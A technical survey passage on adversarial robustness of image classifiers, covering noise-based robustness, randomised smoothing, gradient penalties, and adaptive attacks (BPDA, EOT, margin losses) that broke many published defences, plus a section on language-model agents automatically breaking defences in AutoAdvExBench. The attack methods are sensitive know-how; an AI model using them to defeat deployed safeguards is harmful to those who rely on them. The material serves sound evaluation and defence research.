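Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The dimension no longer appears in the formula. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the formula to argue that resistance to noise and resistance to attack are closely linked. If 1% of noisy copies cause errors at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times that distance.

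This is the same geometry as the √d gap. In high dimensions, nearly all the surface of a sphere lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off 1% of the surface must pass very near the centre. A 1% error rate under noise is therefore high enough to imply that small adversarial perturbations exist. For a linear classifier's boundary to be 0.5 away from the input, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million.

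Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some trained on noisy images and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its boundaries were farther away than its error rates under noise implied. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are about as small as error rates under noise predict, and need no special explanation.

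The agreement is looser for single images. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack free to pick any class reached "indri" at 0.024. Among whole networks, Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits is also an exception. It resists small attacks much better than an ordinary network but is no better under noise, because its boundary is far from flat.

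Ford and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any model. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, for a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the errors as far from the noisy copies as possible. However, the bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, and an attacker usually starts from the clean image. A network could be correct everywhere within a distance of 1 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond it. It would then fail on all noise at σ = 0.1 and still resist every attack up to 1. The link between noise errors and attacks on clean images is a pattern observed in trained networks, and the digit network shows that training can break it.

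Noise is still useful for rejecting weak defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, coarser colour depth and random resizing, that earlier work had shown to rely on gradient masking. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that does improve it has passed only a minimum test. High accuracy under noise is also hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network they trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

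### Training on noisy images

If noise reveals some of a network's weaknesses, training on noisy images might remove them. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that training with small noise amounts to penalising the network's slope. Let y(x) be the output, t the target, ½(y − t)² the loss, and ξ a noise vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance η².

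1. For small noise, y(x + ξ) is approximately y(x) + ξ·∇y plus a term for the curvature.
2. Averaging the loss over the noise removes everything linear in ξ. What the noise adds is (η²/2)‖∇y‖² and a second term proportional to (y − t) times the curvature.
3. When training reaches its minimum, the output at each x is close to the average target there. The error y − t then averages to nearly zero, and the curvature term drops out.

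Training on noise therefore has the same minimum, to this order, as training on clean data with the extra loss

(η²/2) · average of ‖∇y‖² over the data.

A designer can also add this penalty directly, without adding noise. For the cross-entropy loss with outputs y between 0 and 1, Bishop derived a similar penalty in which each squared slope is divided by y(1 − y), so slopes are penalised more heavily where the network is confident. The argument holds when the network is flexible enough to reach the average target and the noise is small enough to ignore higher-order terms.

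The penalty is weak against an attacker because noise is spread over all directions. If the slope at an image has length 2 and the margin is 0.6, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reduce the margin by about 1.0, enough to cause an error. Gaussian noise of the same length has a standard deviation of 0.009 per number and typically changes the output by 0.018. It adds only about 0.00016 to the squared loss, so reducing the slope barely lowers the training loss. Noise 55 times as long would change the output as much as the attacker does, but the small-noise approximation is unreliable at that size.

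Averaging over images hides further weaknesses. The average squared slope is 1 if the slope is 10 at one image in a hundred and zero at the rest. If that image has a margin of 1, an attacker needs a perturbation of only about 0.1. The penalty also acts only at the training points, as any gradient penalty does.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise when the classifier runs as well as during training, and this makes a guarantee possible. It starts from any base classifier f and defines a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often to x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible ℓ2 guarantee for this vote, improving on looser bounds from earlier work. If the winning class has a vote share of at least p, with p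 above one half, then

g gives the same answer for every perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With p = 0.9, it is 0.32. If the runner-up class's share of the votes is known to be at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger when the remaining votes are split among several classes.

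The proof asks how many votes an attacker could possibly take away.

1. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The vote share changes because the shifted cloud puts more weight on some regions and less on others.
2. Many base classifiers would give the winning class a share of p at x. The one that loses the most votes is wrong exactly where the shift adds the most weight, which is the region farthest along δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, this worst case is a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
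3. After the shift, the winning class still has a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the example with p = 0.99, an attack of length 0.5 leaves the winning class with at least 63% of the vote. The bound is tight because, for any perturbation longer than the certified radius, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a different winning class at the perturbed input. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about f. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size and can include an image filter applied after the noise.

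The result is also a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a class's vote share, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Since Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, Φ⁻¹(p) acts as a margin above a vote share of one half, and dividing it by 1/σ gives the radius. The vote makes the classifier smooth without limiting the network's weights.

The radius is the same expression as the distance in Ford and colleagues' formula, since −Φ⁻¹(0.01) equals Φ⁻¹(0.99). For a linear classifier with two classes, the vote always agrees with the original classifier, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. For a neural network, Ford and colleagues' formula estimates the distance to the network's own boundary and relies on that boundary being nearly flat. The certificate doesn't need this assumption, but it applies to the voted classifier g instead of the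 network itself.

The network f inside a smoothed classifier can remain easy to attack. Suppose that f is correct everywhere except within a distance of 0.1 of a CIFAR-10 image. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, so practically no noisy copy lands in that region. The vote over noisy copies is therefore nearly unanimous and the certified radius is large, although f misclassifies the image itself. The certificate applies only to the vote, so someone who runs f once to save time has no guarantee.

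#### What the vote costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share. The procedure abstains if that bound is not above one half. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On their graphics card, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours.

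Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. The number of samples required grows very quickly beyond this point, so a much larger radius needs more noise.

Predicting without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Even inside the certified radius, an attacker can shift the image until the vote is almost tied, so that the classifier often abstains, though it will still rarely give a wrong answer.

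The largest drawback is lower accuracy. A network trained only on clean images usually fails under strong noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on images with the same noise used in the vote. Heavier noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the image. The table shows the best noise level they found for each radius on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified robust accuracy |
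|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. But a radius of 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image shrinks to 0.33/255 when converted to ℓ∞ as before. Larger images tolerate more noise, since averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels reduces the noise level to a quarter. This partly offsets the smaller ℓ∞ radius.

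### Noise and attacks across training methods

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on both kinds of robustness, using 229 networks and seven datasets. Its average-case score is the probability that a correctly classified image keeps its label under random noise. For the worst case, it reports robust accuracy under several attacks, including AutoAttack. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform on every pixel value, up to the stated size, and the attack budget is 8/255, or about 0.03.

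| Training method | Clean accuracy | Labels kept, noise up to 0.03 | Labels kept, noise up to 0.12 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Worst of several noise draws (CVaR) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| Adversarial training aimed at noise (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% |

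The network trained on uniform noise keeps 99.12% of its labels under random noise as large as the attacker's perturbations, but it has no measurable robust accuracy. Adversarial training improves both scores. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise gives some protection against attacks. However, their noise was much heavier, with σ up to 0.4, and they measured the protection only with PGD.

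CVaR training shows how a weak attack can hide the difference between resisting random noise and resisting an attacker. The method draws 20 noisy copies of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. The resulting network's robust accuracy was 41.79% under ten steps of PGD and 33.45% under twenty. It fell to 0.0% under both AutoAttack and a second strong attack, which suggests gradient masking.

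Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also produces resistance to noise, and that separate methods for it may have little practical use. Their average-case score favours this conclusion because it leaves out every image that a network gets wrong without noise. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under noise. For noise up to 0.03, that share is 93.3% after training on uniform noise, 92.6% after ordinary training and 83.5% after adversarial training with PGD. Adversarial training overtakes uniform-noise training only when the noise reaches between 0.08 and 0.1, about three times the attack budget. Even at 0.12, a network trained on Gaussian noise matches the adversarially trained network, at about 80%.

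Training on noise is also much faster. One pass through the training data took 3 seconds, the same as ordinary training, compared with 30 seconds for PGD and 160 for AT-PR. For a system that faces only mild random noise, adversarial training takes ten times as much computation and lowers accuracy by about ten points.

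## How an attacker adapts to a smoothness defence

Gradient masking probably caused the CVaR network's collapse under AutoAttack. It is a particular risk for smoothness defences because many of them make gradients small, which can stall an attack that follows gradients even if the model is no harder to fool.

Gradient masking in these defences usually arises because the loss is flat around the data, a preprocessing step has no useful derivative, or the model behaves randomly at test time. Attackers have a standard technique for each case.

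### Flat regions around the data

PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, which flattens as the network becomes confident. With two classes and a margin of m, the loss gradient is as long as the margin gradient multiplied by 1/(1 + eᵐ). For a margin of 10, this multiplier is about 0.00005, and an attack that uses only the gradient's sign can still take a step. For a margin of 200, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving the attack without a direction.

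The remedy is to attack the margin directly by maximising the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The attacker uses the network's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, so the size of the gradient does not depend on the network's confidence.

Rescaling a model's scores may not be enough to break a defence. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 defence that assigns each image to the nearest of ten fixed class centres in the network's feature space. The defence's highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the scores by a large constant reduced robust accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then ignored the scores and minimised the distance from the image's features to each wrong class's centre in turn, which brought robust accuracy below 0.5%.

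The scores themselves can also be flat. At x = 0, the earlier example tanh((x − 0.1)/0.01) has a slope of 0.0000008, and 32-bit software that computes the slope in the usual way gets exactly zero. Gaussian kernel models with a short length scale can lose their gradients for the same reason. The attacker can respond by running the attack from several random starting points within the budget and keeping the most damaging result. A starting point may land directly on an error in one dimension, but this almost never happens in an image's thousands of dimensions, so restarts help there only if some starting points have informative gradients.

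The attack's step size and number of steps also matter. One defence combined several networks and trained them to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% against ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, beyond which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times per image reduced accuracy to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image well outside the budget and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times on the images still classified correctly reduced it to 0%.

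An attacker needs a different method for a function with many small plateaus, because the gradient on each plateau is valid only over a tiny distance. The k-Winners-Take-All defence creates such plateaus on purpose by keeping only the largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at each step. This effectively smooths the model, so the averaged gradient shows the overall trend across the plateaus. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for an ordinarily trained network and from a reported 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

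### Preprocessing without a useful derivative

A defence might round every pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. The rounded value is constant except where it jumps between levels, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, obtains a usable gradient by replacing the rounding step with a differentiable approximation during the backward pass.

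1. The attacker chooses a differentiable function that behaves roughly like the blocked step. For rounding or denoising, this is often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.
2. To compute the network's output, the attack uses the real step.
3. To compute the gradient, it uses the stand-in's derivative in place of the real one.

If g is the preprocessing, f the classifier and the identity the stand-in, the attack uses

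∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

BPDA takes the image, the full defence and the stand-in, and returns an approximate gradient that any gradient attack can use. In the rounding example, neighbouring levels are 0.14 apart. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change a pixel's rounded value only if the pixel starts within 0.031 of the midpoint between two levels. About 44% of evenly spread values are that close, and each one that crosses the midpoint changes after rounding by more than four times the budget.

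BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. The attack also has to use the defence's real step when it computes the output. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the stand-in for both the output and the gradient was far less effective and sometimes useless.

BPDA can fail when the stand-in is a poor match for the step it replaces. The ME-Net defence discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, and its designers attacked it assuming that the reconstruction resembled the original. Tramèr and colleagues found that one of its reconstruction methods produced output close to the image with the pixels still missing. They tried a stand-in for the reconstruction alone, but this worked slightly worse than replacing both the discarding and the reconstruction with the identity.

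Many filters need no stand-in because they are differentiable. A plain blur multiplies the image by a fixed matrix B, so the exact gradient is Bᵀ∇f(Bx). Tramèr and colleagues attacked a more elaborate filter, the robust sparse Fourier transform, which keeps only the largest frequency components of an image. Its designers had claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who may change any 55 pixels. Every operation in the filter was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues could run an existing attack on the filter and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a network with no defence. The original tests had instead used perturbations made for the unfiltered network.

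### Randomness at test time

If a defence transforms its input at random, the gradient for one draw may be of little use for the next. An attacker who knows the distribution of the randomness, but not the particular draw, can use expectation over transformation (EOT). For a random transformation t, the attack averages k gradients at each step:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

EOT estimates the gradient of the average output from the current image and k fresh draws of the transformation. The estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√k, while the computation grows in proportion to k. Ten draws per step were enough against one defence that randomly switches off neurons, and Tramèr and colleagues used 40 against ME-Net. If the random step also lacks a derivative, an attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

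The attacker has to make new random draws at each step. A defence that randomly resizes and pads the image was first tested with an attack optimised against a small, fixed set of patterns, and its designers described a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbations had overfitted to those patterns. When they used new draws at each step, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted it as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

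Averaging finished perturbations is also a poor substitute for averaging gradients. If no single attack makes much progress, the average of several is unlikely to do better. The adaptive attack in the paper on mixup inference, a defence that blends each image with randomly chosen others, averaged perturbations in this way.

EOT also fails when the attack optimises the wrong objective. *The Odds are Odd* proposes a defence that rejects an image if its scores shift too much under random noise, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. Adding EOT to PGD helped the attacker little. PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, and the detector flags the image because that confidence drops sharply under noise. Tramèr and colleagues instead used EOT to make the attacked image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. The network then misclassified every image without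 triggering the detector.

Randomised smoothing also uses noise at test time, but its certificate applies to every attack, including EOT.

### Checks for a masked gradient

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", which introduced BPDA, also lists signs that an attack has failed because of gradient masking. Most of them rest on the fact that an attacker with more information or a larger budget can always do at least as well as one with less.

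- Attacks that use only queries or another network should not beat attacks that use the defence's own gradients. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off switches, failed this check. With adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' gradient attack but only 67% against perturbations made on a different network.
- Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give grey only one label, so with ten equally common classes it cannot be right more than 10% of the time. A defence based on error-correcting codes had reported nearly 40% at this budget.
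- Additional steps should eventually stop helping. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps tested, the attack has not converged and the reported figure is too high. The CVaR network failed this check.
- PGD should beat the one-step attack, since it can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- Random search should not find errors that a gradient attack misses, even with 100,000 samples, given how weak random perturbations are in high dimensions.

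The defence based on error-correcting codes had numerically unstable gradients because its implementation applied a squashing function, took a logarithm, and later took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and attacked the margin, which reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five restarts, reduced it to below 5%.

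A defence can pass these checks even when its reported robust accuracy is too high. One defence used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class and assigned each image to the class whose detector gave the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues found no sign of masking and initially expected the defence to withstand attack. But the designers had tested it with an attack that maximised the highest wrong-class score and ignored the correct class's score, so the attack could waste its perturbation budget raising both. An attack that maximised the difference between the two scores, targeting one wrong class at a time, reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

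### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The adapted attacks circumvented six of these completely and succeeded on 45% of attempts against the seventh, Defense-GAN. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

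One of the six was a set of five image transformations: cropping and rescaling, coarser colour depth, JPEG compression, image quilting and total-variation smoothing. Quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images, and total-variation smoothing drops random pixels and fills the gaps with the smoothest image consistent with the remaining pixels. Another of the six, PixelDefend, uses a generative model to replace the input with a more probable image close to it. Three of the thirteen defences circumvented in 2020 were similar: the sparse Fourier transform, ME-Net and mixup inference.

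The table compares the accuracy that designers reported with the result of an adapted attack. The ℓ∞ budget is about 8/255, except for the image transformations, which were tested with a small ℓ2 budget.

| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest image transformation | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
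| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Adding a masking step to adversarial training can make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained ME-Net scored 32%, while the same architecture reaches over 40% without masking. This is probably because masking also weakens the attack used during training, so the network never learns from strong perturbations. Mixup inference had little effect on the underlying network, which scored 42.5% without it.

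ME-Net without adversarial training is a partial exception to this record. Tramèr and colleagues attacked its classifier directly, without the preprocessing, and could not get accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and reconstructed images therefore produced some real robustness, though much less than originally reported.

Neither survey included a gradient penalty or a network with a constrained Lipschitz constant, and the 2018 survey excluded two defences with proofs. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on filters and randomness, but weaker evidence about methods that limit the slope directly.

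### How evaluation has changed

Designers rarely tested their own defences with adaptive attacks in 2017. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, about a third did so in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But the attacks they used were still often poor. Designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, ran it for too few steps or combined too many goals in one loss, whereas the attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler.

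Non-standard versions of an attack could also make a defence look more robust than it is. For one defence, the designers deliberately left the sign operation out of PGD, so the attack's steps became tiny whenever the network was confident. At a budget of 0.1, this version succeeded on 8.5% of images with a cross-entropy loss and on over 32% with a margin loss. The two losses usually give results within a few points of each other. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns more broadly against relying on off-the-shelf attack software without validating it.

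AutoAttack's fixed settings leave less room for such differences, and researchers now use it routinely, even in work on other subjects. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images per model. The paper cites a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and others, which also includes adaptive attacks and evidence of convergence.

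Researchers have been slower to apply these standards to language-model defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking twelve such defences, fully or substantially, and describes their adaptive evaluation as worse than that of image classifiers a decade earlier.

#### Can an AI agent adapt the attack?

If adapting an attack takes expert judgement, automating it would remove a bottleneck. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language-model agents can adapt attacks. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to perturb the images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images fell below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark contains 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 51 implementations from real research code.

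An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but far fewer of the 51 real implementations. The paper reports 9 in one place and 6 in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13) but more real implementations (11).

The agents worked in four stages. Of the 51 defences with real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 of those differentiable, found a useful single-step gradient attack on 13, and broke 11 with the full iterative attack. Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow. But when a defence's masked gradients pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right fix.

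One of the defences, SABRE, filters an image's frequency components and then reconstructs the image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of one implementation from 99.8% to 3.1% and of another from 87.9% to 18.6%. The accuracy of a third stayed above 99% against every agent. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the agents often failed for software reasons.

Results improved within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and that a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Those figures date from July 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed published ones against language models.

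### Smoother models and attackers without the weights

An attacker who cannot see the network's weights has two main options. A query-based attack sends many altered images to the target and uses the outputs to improve the alterations. A transfer attack makes perturbations on a surrogate, a separate network the attacker controls, and relies on the target making the same mistakes. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, argue that smoothness, meaning low curvature of the loss as the input changes, makes a network more resistant to query-based attacks but more vulnerable to transfer attacks.

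The experiments varied the curvature through the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates during training. Lower learning rates produced more sharply curved networks. The first four rows of the table show the effect for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The query-based attack was Square Attack, limited to 500 queries per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
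|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| Learning rate 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Best combination of settings found | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, where raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered robust accuracy from 20% to 11% against transfer attacks but raised it from 12% to 34% against query attacks.

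For queries, the argument starts from a lower bound on the length of a successful perturbation. If c is the increase in loss that the attacker needs, g the gradient at the image and σ the largest curvature there, the length is at least

c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³.

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the guaranteed distance is 0.4 when σ is 0.4, but only 0.1 when σ is 1.6. Higher curvature weakens the guarantee but does not prove that a shorter attack exists. The bound applies to every attack on the target, whether or not it uses queries.

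The transfer argument is less secure. Zimmer and Karame derive an upper limit on the probability that a perturbation fools both networks. The target's contribution to it is

ξ / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²),

where ξ is the target's average loss, ℓ the smallest loss it assigns to any wrong label, B its largest gradient length and S the greatest similarity between the two networks' gradients. They state that the limit falls as σ rises. In the formula, however, a larger σ shrinks the denominator and raises the limit. The claim holds only if S falls enough at the same time to compensate.

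S does appear to fall, since the median similarity between a surrogate and the target was about 0.25 at high learning rates and close to 0 at the lowest. But this drop can have little effect on the limit. With ξ = 0.1, ℓ = 3, B = 2 and ε = 0.5, a drop in S from 0.25 to 0 only offsets a rise in σ from 1 to about 1.33. If σ rises to 3, the limit goes up from 0.10 to 0.18 despite the drop in S. The theorem does not explain the measured resistance to transfer, and a mismatch between the two networks' gradients is a more plausible cause.

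If mismatch between surrogate and target is the cause, an attacker who knows the defence would first try to remove it by training surrogates at the target's lower learning rate. Zimmer and Karame did not test this, as all ten of their surrogates used default training settings. Their limit of 500 queries also favours the defender, since AutoAttack allows Square Attack ten times as many. Networks trained at low learning rates were less accurate, so smaller margins may account for some of their weakness against query attacks.

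The table also shows that the two kinds of robustness can improve together. A search over 100 combinations of training settings found one that made the network more robust to both attacks than any learning rate in the table did. Adversarial training did much better still, although Bietti and colleagues argued that it too limits how fast a network's output can vary. The tension therefore seems specific to ordinarily trained networks attacked through surrogates that resemble them, and does not show that smoothness in general makes transfer attacks easier.

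## Penalising the input gradient during training

A gradient penalty adds the size of the input gradient to the loss that training minimises:

L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖

Here L is the ordinary loss on a clean training image x with label y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training pushes the network to classify the training images correctly while keeping the loss flat around each one. This method takes less computation than adversarial training because it needs no attack during training. Its weakness is that it controls the slope only at the training images, while an attacker can move away from them.

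### The link to adversarial training

For small perturbation budgets, training on one-step attacks is nearly the same as penalising the input gradient. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) show this with a short expansion in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*.

1. A one-step attack moves the image from x to x + εd, where d is the attack direction.
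2. For small ε, the loss at the new point is L(x) + ε d·∇L(x), plus terms of order ε².
3. For the attacker's best direction, d·∇L equals ‖∇L‖₁ under an ℓ∞ budget and ‖∇L‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget.

To first order, one-step adversarial training against an ℓ∞ attacker minimises L + ε‖∇L‖₁. This first-order expansion determines both the penalty's strength, λ = ε, and its norm.

The choice of norm matters a lot in high dimensions. An ℓ2 penalty treats two CIFAR-10 images alike if their gradients both have Euclidean length 1. But if one gradient is concentrated in a single entry, its ℓ1 norm is 1, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the loss by about 0.03. If the other is spread evenly over all 3,072 entries, its ℓ1 norm is 55, and the attacker can raise the loss by 1.74.

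Many researchers square the norm. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared penalty by replacing the attacker's fixed budget with a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ) for a perturbation v. If the greatest curvature of the loss is C, the attacker's best net gain is at most (λ/2)‖∇L‖², in the dual norm, with

λ = δ / (1 − δC).

This requires δ to be below 1/C. With δ = 0.1, λ is 0.1 for a loss with no curvature, 0.2 for C = 5 and 1 for C = 9, and it grows without limit as C approaches 10. A gradient penalty can therefore replace adversarial training only when the curvature C is small compared with 1/δ.

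### Computing the penalty

Penalising the input gradient adds a derivative to the training objective, so updating the weights involves differentiating that derivative. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun did this in the early 1990s with double backpropagation, which they used to help networks generalise to new data.

1. A forward pass computes the loss.
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient, and the software records every operation in that pass.
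3. The software computes the norm of the gradient and adds it to the loss. A second backward pass, through the recorded operations as well as the original ones, gives the derivatives with respect to the weights.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that penalising the input gradient during training never involves building the full matrix of second derivatives. For a network with 10 million weights and 3,072 inputs, that matrix would have about 31 billion entries.

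Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five passes through the network per batch for double backpropagation, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. On their hardware, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 0.75 seconds with ordinary training and 2.94 seconds with adversarial training.

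Finlay and Oberman avoid differentiating twice. They compute the gradient once, treat its direction d as fixed, and measure how much the loss rises over a short step h:

‖∇L(x)‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)².

Against an ℓ∞ attacker, d is the sign of the gradient, divided by √N, where N is the number of values in the image. Ordinary backpropagation on the right-hand side then gives the weight update. This was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation on the CIFAR-10 networks tested and 10% faster on the MNIST networks.

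The shortcut also penalises some curvature, because the difference in loss includes any bending between the two points. But with their step of h = 0.01, each value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by only about 0.05/255, roughly 1/170 of the usual attack budget of 8/255. If h were large enough to move every value by 8/255, the difference would be exactly the rise in loss under the one-step attack.

### Early results

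Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation as a defence on small images of digits and letters. They chose the penalty weight λ by accuracy on one-step perturbations generated on other networks, considering only values that kept at least 97% of clean accuracy. Against such transferred perturbations, the penalised networks generally outperformed adversarially trained ones at budgets above the 0.3 used in adversarial training.

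However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable when attacked using their own gradients. Perturbations made on a penalised network also fooled every other network, whatever its defence. An attacker who knew about the penalty could train a surrogate with it. Much of the measured resistance therefore depended on the attacker using a surrogate trained without the penalty. The adversarial training in the comparison and all the accuracy measurements used single-step attacks.

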